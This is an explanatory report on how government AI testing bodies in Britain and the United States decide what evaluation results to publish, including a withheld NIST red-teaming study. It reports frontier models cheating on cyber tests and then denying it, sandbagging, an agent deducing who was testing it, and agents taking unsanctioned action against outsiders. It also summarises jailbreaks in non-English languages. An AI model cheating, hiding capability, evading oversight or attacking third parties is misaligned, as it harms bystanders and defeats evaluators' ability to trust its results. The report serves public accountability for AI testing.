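# Publication Review at Government AI Safety Institutes and National Laboratories

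## Which government bodies test frontier AI models, and what could they publish?

Since late 2023, several governments have set up bodies to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The tests, or evaluations, measure what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards stop it from giving harmful help. Safeguards include refusal training and output filters. Developers often give testers access before a model's public release (pre-deployment access), sometimes with the safeguards turned down so that testers can see what the model would do without them. Much of what the testers learn would interest voters, but some of it would also interest rival companies and people planning an attack. Documents therefore go through publication review, in which the institution carries out scientific, legal, security, commercial and, at times, political checks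 before release.

The two main government bodies that test frontier AI models are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI also draws on the US national laboratories, which handled nuclear secrets long before they began testing AI models.

### The British institute

Rishi Sunak's government launched UK AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, the successor to the Frontier AI Taskforce. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave it three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and sharing information among companies, governments and the public. The department promised that the institute would "make its work available to the world", but said it would share evaluation results with other countries only where it could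 do so "safely, securely and appropriately". That condition leaves much to the judgment of whoever decides what is appropriate. In its later publication policy, the institute tries to meet both the promise and the condition.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that "Safety" in the UK institute's name would become "Security". In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government linked the new name to chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud, and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, but the government brought in the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the Home Office as partners and promised closer work with the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute will probably need a partner's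 consent to publish findings that rely on that partner's sensitive knowledge.

The institute has since moved closer to the prime minister. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office announced in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) that it would take over UK AISI and that other departments would take over the science department's functions. The government's page for the AI Security Institute now lists it under the Cabinet Office. By October the AI minister had a seat at the cabinet table, according to Narayan (2026) in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff.

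That closeness can speed up publication. On 30 November 2026, the prime minister's office published a four-page letter to Andy Burnham from the AI Security Institute (2026), dated the day before. The institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham called for an international agreement on AI the same day. A warning that supports the government's case is probably the easiest kind to clear for publication, so the letter is weak evidence of how an unwelcome warning would be handled.

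### The American centre

CAISI began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it but kept it within NIST. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), said the centre would sign voluntary agreements with developers, lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that might threaten national security, and compare American AI systems with those of adversaries. The department also wanted the same small office to be industry's main point of contact in government and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

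The centre was renamed a second time in autumn 2026, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows an executive order in which President Donald Trump renamed AI "super intelligence"; *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the scramble at NASA to comply. The text below uses the older abbreviation, CAISI, for both periods.

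CAISI's budget is very small. Members of the House of Representatives, in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), put NIST's latest appropriation at $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for CAISI. That $10 million is about half of one percent of NIST's appropriation, and it is a maximum, since the congressional wording in Federal Budget IQ's *fy26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* is "up to $10,000,000". The British institute has roughly eight times as much money as CAISI.

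CAISI's place in the government has become less clear. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Bennet reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in (*Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October, Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, head of the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). Lutnick had reportedly invited the two to co-manage the centre about six months earlier.

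In November the Associated Press, relying on two unnamed former officials, described a looser arrangement in which CAISI officials reported informally to a White House office. The centre still formally belongs to the Commerce Department, but people outside the department may have had a say over its work since about April 2026, before it stopped publishing evaluations that June.

### The laboratories and the TRAINS taskforce

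The federal government owns the Department of Energy's national laboratories, but universities, companies and non-profit organisations run most of them under contract. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the best known, design nuclear weapons. Scientists at these laboratories usually work for the contractor and handle government information, and their AI papers go through classification and export-control review before outsiders may read them.

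CAISI has a formal route to this expertise. In November 2024 NIST, in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, announced a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. The institute that became CAISI took the chair. The first members were

- the Defense Department, with its AI office and the National Security Agency;
- the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories;
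- the Homeland Security Department, with its cybersecurity agency;
- the National Institutes of Health.

By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies. They lend specialists and equipment, develop test methods together, and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers. The subjects include nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

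NIST is a standards agency with no reason to employ weapons designers, but a test of whether a model could assist a bomb-maker is worth little unless someone who knows the answers grades it. NIST therefore has good reason to want other agencies' help, though that help makes the results harder to publish. A TRAINS result may contain one agency's classified information (which the law restricts to people with clearance), another agency's methods and a company's trade secrets, and the chair of the taskforce can't waive the other members' rules.

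### Testing without a veto

UK AISI and CAISI are not regulators and do not decide whether a developer may release a model. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote at the start that the UK institute would not designate any system as "safe" and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute might gain binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered for the government that existing regulators should handle most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). CAISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers.

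This makes publication matter more than it does for an ordinary inspectorate. ABC News contrasted AI testing with car safety, where federal researchers crash-test cars, share the data with the public and set national standards. An AI testing institute that finds something alarming can tell the developer, brief officials or publish. Private warnings may well work, and UK AISI's staff work with companies on fixes. But if the institute never publishes, outsiders can't tell whether the developer acted on the warning.

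### One evaluation, from access to report

In a hypothetical but typical case, a model is a few weeks from launch, and an institute wants to know how much the model could help someone break into computer networks.

The developer and the institute first agree on terms, such as which version the testers get, for how long, with which safeguards active, and who may see the results. The testers then choose or build tasks, such as twenty practice networks with a hidden file in each. They run the model on every task several times, through software that lets it type commands, and log each attempt. (UK AISI releases much of its testing software for free, including a tool called Inspect.) Other testers may attack the safeguards, with methods that range from automated attacks on the whole system to close study of a single filter. The institute then scores the results, compares them with those of earlier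 models, writes a draft, gets comments from the developer and puts the draft through publication review. By the end it holds five kinds of material, some much easier to release than others.

The simplest result to publish is the headline score, which is that the model found the file in fourteen of twenty networks. An attacker learns almost nothing useful from that. The developer might object because it doesn't want a bad score, or an alarmingly high one, in the news on launch day. An appointed official who has been telling the public something different might object too. Security agencies have a weaker case, except when the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. People can then use a high score on a dangerous skill to choose which model to download, and nobody can withdraw the model once it is released.

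Government institutes can publish comparisons of several models. In the AI Security Institute's comparison of cyber skills, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. These figures wouldn't help anyone hack, and they are useful for policy because they suggest how long restricting closed models would delay access to similar capabilities in open-weight ones. But comparisons draw more objections than single scores. Every developer except the top-ranked one has a reason to complain, and developers whose unreleased models are included have a stronger reason than most. A minister in trade talks may also object if the institute ranks a foreign company's model at the top or bottom.

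The testers themselves are often the first to object to publishing test tasks. Once questions are public, they end up in training data, and later models score well because they were trained on the answers. For biology or nuclear topics, a security agency will add that a good question reveals which step is hard. The British government has said that only governments can run national-security evaluations because such knowledge is sensitive. A common compromise is to release the software and a few harmless sample tasks.

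Transcripts, the full logs of what the testers typed and what the model did, are the best evidence an outside scientist could get. They show whether a model failed because it lacked the skill or because a tool crashed. They are also awkward to release. A developer may fear that rivals will use them to learn how the model reasons or train on its answers, and if the model succeeded at something dangerous, readers could follow the log to do the same.

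The last category is working attacks on the safeguards, such as a prompt that reliably gets past a model's refusals. Almost everyone objects to publishing an attack while it still works. The usual answer is coordinated disclosure, in which the testers tell the developer first and publish later on agreed terms. Testers can publish the general finding that safeguards are weak, because it gives no one a method. In 2023, for example, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology stated openly that the safeguards of the day could not stop determined people from misusing AI systems.

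### Four grounds for withholding

People object to release on one of four grounds, which are easy to confuse because all four can apply to the same report.

Commercial confidentiality protects the developer's trade secrets, unreleased products and anything else the access terms include. Part of this protection ends when the product goes on sale, and the developer can also waive it.

Withholding a finding for security reasons is meant to protect the public from anyone who might use it to do harm, so the decision depends on what a reader could do with the text. That can change over time, as when a developer fixes a weakness, though for a weapons recipe it may never change.

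Export controls restrict sharing certain technology with foreigners. US law counts releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). Fundamental research, which scientists do with the intention of publishing openly, is exempt from the US rules if it meets set conditions. The controls therefore tend to affect code, unpublished data and conversations with colleagues more than finished papers meant for publication.

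Release becomes a political matter when it would embarrass a government, contradict its policy or annoy a company it is courting. Some critics of CAISI's new reporting line worry that its findings "could be altered or muted in deference to the tech industry", according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Others in the same report thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain faces a similar temptation, since the press release that renamed UK AISI also announced a partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. Officials in both countries therefore have motives unrelated to whether a document is accurate or dangerous, though none of this proves that anyone has suppressed a finding.

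When a report fails to appear, outsiders can't see whether the reason was commercial, security, export or political. Commercial, security and export objections usually apply to particular passages, which an institute can cut before publishing the rest. If the institute withholds the whole report, including the headline score, those objections become a less likely explanation and politics a more plausible one. This is only a presumption, because access terms might cover even the existence of a test, and the score may be the sensitive part for an open-weight model.

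## How does the UK AI Security Institute decide what to publish?

UK AISI has never published its full procedure for clearing documents. But it has made a few short policy statements, and since May 2024 it has released enough results for an outsider to infer much of how it decides what to publish from what it included and omitted.

### The stated policy

In the founding paper of November 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised to make the institute's work available to the world and wrote that governments should provide "publicly accountable evaluations" of AI systems. It complained that most testing of the leading models took place inside the companies, where nobody else could verify the results. A reader might reasonably have expected the institute to publish enough for others to check its results.

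Three months later the institute was more guarded. In a February statement on its approach to evaluations, the AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, said it kept details of its methods confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". It aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national-security information. It didn't define "sensitive", so the term could cover most things officials would prefer not to publish.

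In *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, the AI Security Institute wrote that it "cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives" because the work is sensitive. It now withholds some of its research questions as well as some of its findings. It gave no details of its work on dual-use science, meaning scientific skills that can also help someone do harm. The institute wants its findings to reach British policymakers, the US government, national-security partners, other governments and their institutes, and AI developers. It did not list the public, although the agenda is public and meant to attract outside researchers.

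The institute's two stated reasons for secrecy don't last equally long. Once it stops using a test, it no longer has to worry about manipulation, but a question that would help someone make a pathogen is still dangerous.

### When does a known test stop measuring anything?

A test score is informative because the questions are a sample of a larger set of problems. If a model solves eight of ten hacking puzzles it has never seen, it will probably solve most puzzles of that kind. But the score is only evidence that the model remembers the solutions if they have leaked into its training data.

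In its first published results, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (May 2024), the AI Security Institute checked whether leaked solutions had inflated the models' scores. It gave the models 83 public puzzles written for high-school students, 12 public puzzles written for university students, and 10 private puzzles written by its own experts. The models did about as well on the private puzzles as on the public ones, so leaks probably hadn't inflated the scores, though with only 10 private puzzles the check could have missed a moderate leak. The result suggests that a test can still work after it becomes public, and that evaluators who keep some questions private can watch for when it stops working.

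Deliberate manipulation is a bigger problem for tests of safeguards. Suppose an institute published its list of 200 harmful requests. A developer could train its model to refuse those 200 and score perfectly, while the model still complied with close variants. Telling the developer only that the test covers fraud and malware would do much less damage, because the developer would have to improve refusals across both subjects, which would make the safeguard better. The same applies to tests of skill if the developer wants a high score.

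However, a developer might prefer its model to score low on a dangerous skill. Even a list of the tested subjects could, in principle, let the developer train its model to fail at them. Models can underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that sandbagging is harder to detect in a model trained to imitate a weaker one than in a model told to do badly. The institute's publications contain no evidence that any developer has trained a model to fail its tests. The institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests and found no model reasoning aloud about underperforming, though a few models noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently.

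The developer may also see tasks that the institute keeps off its website, because testers typically reach a model through the company's own interface and their questions pass through the company's systems. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) gives "non-logging guarantees" as an example of what evaluators need. These are promises by the company not to record what testers type. Without such a promise, the developer, which has the strongest motive to game the test, can read it.

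Even if a test never leaks, a model can spoil it by cheating or by working out who is running it, and keeping the tasks confidential prevents neither. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the institute checked for cheating on cyber tasks did cheat, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* records that in April 2026 an AI agent inside one of the institute's sealed test environments worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

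The manipulation argument therefore justifies hiding the questions, the answers, any marking guide that contains the answers, and attacks that still work. It is a poor reason to hide the number of questions, the difficulty levels, the scoring rules, the human baselines or the software. Whether it justifies hiding the list of subjects is less clear.

In practice, the institute mostly publishes details of its methods that don't help anyone cheat. In May 2024 it disclosed that its human experts had web search and up to an hour per question. It also reported how well its automated marker agreed with people on partly correct answers (0.52, compared with 0.8 between two humans, where 1 is perfect agreement). In October 2024 it explained that it tunes a model's set-up on one group of tasks and tests it on another. The 2024 sentence about confidential methods is broader than the institute's practice,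 which is easier to defend.

### What the institute has released

The May 2024 post covered five language models from "major labs" and called the models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, the institute ran the tests that April and published in the run-up to an AI summit in Seoul. Clearance can therefore take about a month or less, at least when there is a summit deadline.

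The scores were fairly detailed. Purple and Blue completed 20 to 40% of the short software tasks and none of the long ones. Green complied with up to 28% of private harmful questions when testers made no attempt to trick it. But Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that the results were partial, and that outsiders did not know the models' names or whether the institute had tested the latest versions. The institute gave each developer detailed findings on its own model, but people choosing between products could not avoid Green because they did not know which model it was.

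The institute gave no reason for identifying the five models by colour instead of by name. All five were already in public use, so the purpose wasn't to protect an unreleased product. Withholding the names probably spared the companies some embarrassment at a time when the institute depended on their goodwill for access.

The institute began naming models in its posts in November and December 2024, when it published pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both done jointly with its American counterpart. A year later it described tests for misaligned behaviour in three more Claude models. Those five are the only models named in the titles and summaries of its posts up to December 2025, by which time it had tested more than 30. Other names may appear inside its papers or in the companies' own documents, but the institute had not published a report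 under the model's name for most of the models it had tested.

#### The *Frontier AI Trends Report*

The AI Security Institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report on 18 December 2025. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute wrote that it had previously shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, but that progress had become so fast that the public needed evidence too. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives similar reasons, including transparency, trust and a wish to counter hype.

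The report draws on two years of testing. In late 2023, models completed under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks (those suited to someone with one to three years' experience), and by late 2025 the best ones completed half. Success on self-replication tasks, which are simplified versions of the steps a model would need to take to copy itself across the internet, rose from under 5% to over 60%. A minister or a journalist can use these findings without knowing which models were tested.

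For other purposes, the missing names matter a great deal. The institute compared the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert used a publicly known weakness to get past the first system's protections against biological misuse in ten minutes, but needed more than seven hours to get past the second's. The institute identifies the systems in its report only as Model A and Model B. A hospital or bank deciding which supplier to trust would want to know their names, and so would rivals of the company with the weaker safeguards.

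The institute said it wanted to show trends, not "to benchmark or compare specific models or developers". Most of the charts therefore track the best result so far, which hides how the other models did. The institute also withheld its methods for high-risk tasks "to prevent misuse". In one chart on laboratory troubleshooting, it gave human experts' scores on three tasks (42%, 48% and 64%) but anonymised the tasks.

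The institute said it aimed to publish regular editions, but its list of posts, which runs to late October 2026, has no second one. The nearest thing to a successor is *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which covers only how easily a monitor can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. It used the institute's pre-deployment tests to track the properties that make such monitoring possible, and found many of them weakening, some faster than expected. The institute published it on 2 December with a plain-language post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026).

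#### Named models in 2026

In 2026 the institute named models much more often. It published cyber results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April. Its results for GPT-5.5 followed soon after and covered standard cyber tasks, a simulated multi-step attack and the model's safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In July the institute published a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3 and the comparison of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models. In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

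The July comparison shows how much detail the institute is willing to publish. The AI Security Institute explained its four difficulty levels and its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to break into, and gave the costs of its tests. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that one long attempt on a range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Such figures could help a criminal choose a model, but the institute evidently thought their usefulness to defenders and policymakers outweighed that risk. It also had less need for anyone's consent, since a tester can download an open-weight model without an access agreement.

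On 1 December the AI Security Institute published its strongest result yet, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The post describes the institute's hardest cyber range, which has stronger security controls than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards and noted that the results therefore don't reflect how the public versions behave. It had built its newer ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, which published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on the same day. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the centre told organisations to reassess their risk and expose less of their systems to the internet. A named model and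 a clear result make that advice more persuasive, which may be part of why the institute names models more readily in this field.

#### Tools

The institute is most open with its software. In spring 2024 it released Inspect, the framework it uses to write its tests. Later releases include Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made evaluations, and ControlArena, which is for experiments on controlling untrustworthy AI agents. In 2026 it released an engineering playbook and Transect, which helps evaluators follow what an agent did. Outsiders can use these tools to run the same kind of test as the institute, but they can't repeat the exact test because the institute doesn't publish its private question sets.

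| Output | Models named? | Scores given? | Tasks given? | Left out of the test or the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-model results, May 2024 | No, colours only | Yes, for each model | Types and numbers; the public puzzle sets by name | Model names and versions; private questions; attack prompts |
| *Frontier AI Trends Report*, December 2025 | No | Yes, mostly the best result to date | Types, with some examples | Model and company names; methods for high-risk tasks |
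| Open-weight cyber comparison, July 2026 | Yes | Yes, with costs | Types and difficulty levels | Active defenders; tuning for each model's best performance |
| Zero Energy results, December 2026 | Yes | Yes | The range in outline, plus a technical paper | Results with safeguards on; other companies' models |
| Open-source tools, 2024–2026 | Not applicable | Not applicable | Dozens of evaluations | Private question sets |

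### The working rule

The institute publishes scores whenever it reports a test. It describes the kind of task but withholds its private questions. Whether it names the model depends on the type of document and, it seems, on the subject. It has left model names out of broad surveys that rank companies and included them in reports on one or a few models.

The titles and summaries of the institute's 2026 posts name general-purpose models only for their hacking skill or their conduct as agents, although the institute also tests chemistry and biology skills and gave pooled scores for them in the Trends Report. This is consistent with the research agenda, which does not discuss dual-use science. The most likely reason is that defenders can patch their systems within days of a cyber warning, while the news that a particular model is good at virology is of very little use to a hospital and could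 be more useful to a would-be poisoner.

This is an inference from published documents, which are a biased sample. They would not show whether the institute had shelved a finished report for a bad reason.

### Who signs off?

The institute's documented checks on its publications are scientific. In May 2024 it wrote that its research directors and unnamed "government experts" scrutinised its publications, and that it was building an external panel for peer review. Its list of posts since then includes no announcement of the panel, though by October external advisers were giving feedback on its evaluations.

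That October it also described a form of preregistration, the practice of fixing a study's plan before seeing the data. Staff write, review and approve the experiments and a draft report, including the headline claims they expect to make, before they start work on the model. The institute does this because pre-release testing leaves little time for quality control. It probably also makes findings harder to soften afterwards, since anyone who tried would have to depart from a draft that colleagues had already approved. But the drafts are internal, so outsiders can't compare them with the final reports, and the institute doesn't identify who gives approval.

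Few people inside the institute could make it either. Each pre-release test and each main company has a code name, and only staff on a named list have access.

No public document describes a sign-off by ministers, the security agencies or the advisory board. The founding paper kept Ian Hogarth as chair and had the old taskforce's external board advise the institute, but it gave neither a role in publication. The "government experts" may include people from the security agencies. The National Cyber Security Centre clearly knew about the Zero Energy results in advance, and the officials who wrote the factsheet knew about the Trends Report. The public record doesn't establish whether they could have stopped publication.

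The lack of a written veto isn't very reassuring, because the institute's staff work for a government department whose minister could delay a report with a phone call. A freedom-of-information request might turn up evidence of such a delay, though the law has exemptions for matters such as security and policy advice.

The best evidence that the institute will publish something awkward is its report on its own mistake. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The institute's *Incident Report*, published a week later with a technical report, disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters.

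The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it described the changes it had made, including live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, and said it could resume most evaluations. Later that month it named Mythos 5 as one of the models involved and examined why the model had misbehaved.

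The institute disclosed this embarrassing failure quickly and fairly fully, which is evidence against the idea that it publishes only what makes the government look good. The evidence is weaker because staying silent was not a realistic option. The agents had targeted outsiders, any of whom might have noticed and gone to the press first.

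## How is a US government AI report cleared, and which reports were withheld before 2026?

The American rules for clearing a report are much more detailed than the British ones, and most are public. NIST has its own review boards, and its parent, the Commerce Department, has a public-communications policy for all its agencies. As written, these rules protect research fairly well from political objections, but they seem to have done little to protect a report on a 2024 exercise in attacking AI systems, which NIST never published.

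### The ordinary route

Before NIST scientists may send an AI paper to a publisher, about five colleagues read it: their group leader, two technical reviewers, the division chief and a member of NIST's Editorial Review Board. These readers check the technical quality, the writing and compliance with policy, according to NIST. The board's chair then takes a quick last look before approving the paper. An internal tracking system shows the authors and their managers who has the paper.

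NIST evaluates commercial products only under a formal agreement, and it asks authors to avoid trade names where they can. A report on how a particular company's chatbot failed a test therefore needs such an agreement, which may give the company some say over publication.

If the board rejects a paper, it must tell the authors which changes would get it approved. Authors who still disagree can go to the board's chair and eventually to NIST's director, according to NIST's *Summary Report on Scientific Integrity*. When NIST does technical work for another organisation, including another federal agency, a senior manager must approve any agreement that limits publication or delays it by more than three months after the work ends.

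That summary describes the rules as of about 2011, and NIST has since revised some of them. According to the Department of Commerce's *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025), NIST had streamlined its review by August 2025 and planned to search its tracking records for the points where papers are delayed. Fung, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Changes to the Internal Publication Review Policy*, designed a staff survey on the changes. NIST evidently thought its review was too slow, so a late report is not in itself suspicious.

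NIST's description of the clearance process includes no fixed role for lawyers. Reviewers must withhold anything that a statute, regulation or executive order restricts, so they presumably refer hard cases to counsel.

### Research paper or official statement?

*Public Communications* (2008), a Department of Commerce administrative order that is still in force, sets the department's rules and distinguishes research from official statements. A "fundamental research communication" presents results that scientists would ordinarily publish and contains nothing proprietary, classified or restricted by statute. Most other things that employees publish as part of their jobs, including all news releases, are "official communications".

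| | Research paper | Official document not aimed at the media | News release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves it? | The agency's head or a delegate (at NIST, the review board) | The agency's head or a delegate, and public affairs too if the subject is controversial or newsworthy | The agency's head or a delegate, and public affairs |
| May approval depend on policy implications? | No | The order doesn't forbid it | The order doesn't forbid it |
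| May public affairs staff change the science? | No | No | No |

A paper no longer counts as research if it "also includes matters of policy, budget, or management". The author's immediate supervisor decides which category applies. An AI evaluation can easily change category. A table of scores is research, but if the authors add a paragraph advising agencies not to buy the lowest-scoring model, the document arguably contains policy. Reviewers may then weigh its political consequences, and public affairs should see it if it is likely to interest reporters, as frontier AI usually does. An official may therefore be able to stop a report without breaking a rule, by reclassifying it.

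The department gives its employees a fairly strong right of appeal. They have 45 days to challenge a refusal in writing. If they weren't given a reason for the refusal, they can ask for one and must receive it within two business days. A ruling should follow within two business days of a complete appeal. Appeals over research go to the agency's senior career employee, who isn't a political appointee. An appeal would also leave a useful written record. Outside collaborators can't use this procedure, however, which matters when volunteers and a non-profit organisation did much of the work.

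### The ban on political suppression

NIST's *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024) also commits the agency to ensuring that findings "are not suppressed or altered for political purposes" and forbids censorship and unreasonable delay during clearance. These rules bind political appointees as well as scientists, though appointees may still set research priorities. NIST counts interference as political if political officials carry it out or if the motive is political, so a career manager who shelves a report to please an incoming administration breaks the rules even if nobody in that administration asked for it.

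NIST edited this document on 30 January 2025, ten days into Donald Trump's second term, to comply with one of the president's new orders, but kept the ban. The Commerce Department issued a new version of its own integrity order on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, and had suspended it by August 2025. The department objected in particular to the order's requirements on diversity in hiring and in the production of data.

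In between came Executive Order 14303 of 23 May 2025, the White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. Trump told agencies to meet nine criteria, such as reproducibility, openness about error and unbiased peer review. Four of the order's other provisions affect publication more directly:

- Agencies must publish the data and analysis behind science that clearly affects important public policies or private decisions, subject to security and business confidentiality.
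- For national-security functions, the order applies only as far as the head of the agency decides it should.
- A senior political appointee runs the process for handling alleged violations.
- Until agencies had written new integrity policies, they had to return to those of 19 January 2021, the day before Biden took office.

The duty to publish should favour releasing AI evaluations, which can affect what companies and agencies buy. But much of CAISI's testing concerns national security, so officials could decide the duty doesn't cover it.

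FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, complained in *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025) that nothing in Trump's order prevents political interference before findings are released, although scientists had often reported such interference during his first term. The federation is right about the text. The closest provision is an instruction to protect employees from efforts to deter "consideration of alternative scientific opinions", which concerns dissent more than release. Gehrke and Pacenza (2026), in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression*, went further and accused agencies of using the phrase "gold standard" to justify removing scientific information from public view. They work for a group that monitors government environmental data, and their accusation isn't specifically about AI.

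The Commerce Department expected to replace its suspended order by the end of 2025. The replacement, the department's *Scientific Integrity* (2026), took effect on 19 August 2026, two months after CAISI stopped publishing evaluations. It does not expressly ban political suppression. It bans research misconduct, which includes omitting results so that the research record misleads, but this is hard to apply to an unreleased report because the report never enters the record. A complainant would do better to cite the wider duty to be honest, objective and transparent when communicating science.

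Under the new rules, the department's integrity officer has 14 days to decide whether such a complaint deserves an investigation, and a committee of five has up to 120 days to carry it out. The officer reports to the deputy secretary, who is a political appointee, but must send the inspector general any complaint about someone working directly under the secretary or deputy secretary. Agencies can keep using their own procedures if these don't conflict with the department's. NIST's explicit ban may therefore have survived, though in 2025 NIST was rewriting its integrity directives to fit Trump's order.

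The department did not change its 2008 communications policy throughout this period, so the gold standard order did little to change how NIST papers get approved. The order had more effect on who hears complaints about stalled papers, and political appointees now have more control over that.

### The exercise at CAMLIS

The report that NIST didn't publish came out of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024) announced the programme as a way to learn about AI's effects on people and society, partly through red-teaming. NIST's slides, *ARIA Program Overview*, described it as "Open and Transparent".

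NIST ran the red-teaming with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that works on AI evaluation. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked. An online round in September and October 2024 was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser get its facts wrong and a film guide reveal spoilers.

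The organisers picked people from the 30 highest scorers for a second round on 24–26 October at CAMLIS, a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The targets this time were office products built on generative AI, and four owners had applied to have theirs attacked. Two teams tried to produce harms in six categories. They also had to judge NIST AI 600-1, the agency's guide to generative AI risks, by using it to plan their attacks.

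The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that participants in the study found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. The article summarises an August 2025 WIRED investigation. The targets included Meta's Llama model, Synthesia's avatar generator, the modelling platform Anote and a security product made by Robust Intelligence, now owned by Cisco. Participants writing in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati could get Llama to explain how to join terrorist groups. They got other systems to disclose personal data or help with cyberattacks.

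The total of 139 is a poor measure of how serious the weaknesses were, since it counts every failed safeguard equally, whether the result was a rude video or usable help for a hacker. The specific findings were probably more useful. A company that had tested its refusals only in English would have wanted to know about the findings on Marathi and Gujarati. NIST would have learned that participants found some categories in its own guide too vague to use.

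### Why didn't the report come out?

Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the findings stayed private to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. WIRED also reported that NIST had held back other AI documents for the same reason. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment.

Good evidence indicates that the report existed and that NIST didn't publish it. A participant with a blog at Williams College wrote in *unofficial publication* (2025) that "the report we wrote" had never appeared. *Red Teaming*, posted on the same blog in the autumn of 2024 while the online round was still going on, shows that the blogger was involved. The blogger hinted at a motive by pointing out that it was January 2025 and inviting readers to draw their own conclusions. However, the blogger may not have known who made the decision, and may also have been one of WIRED's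 sources.

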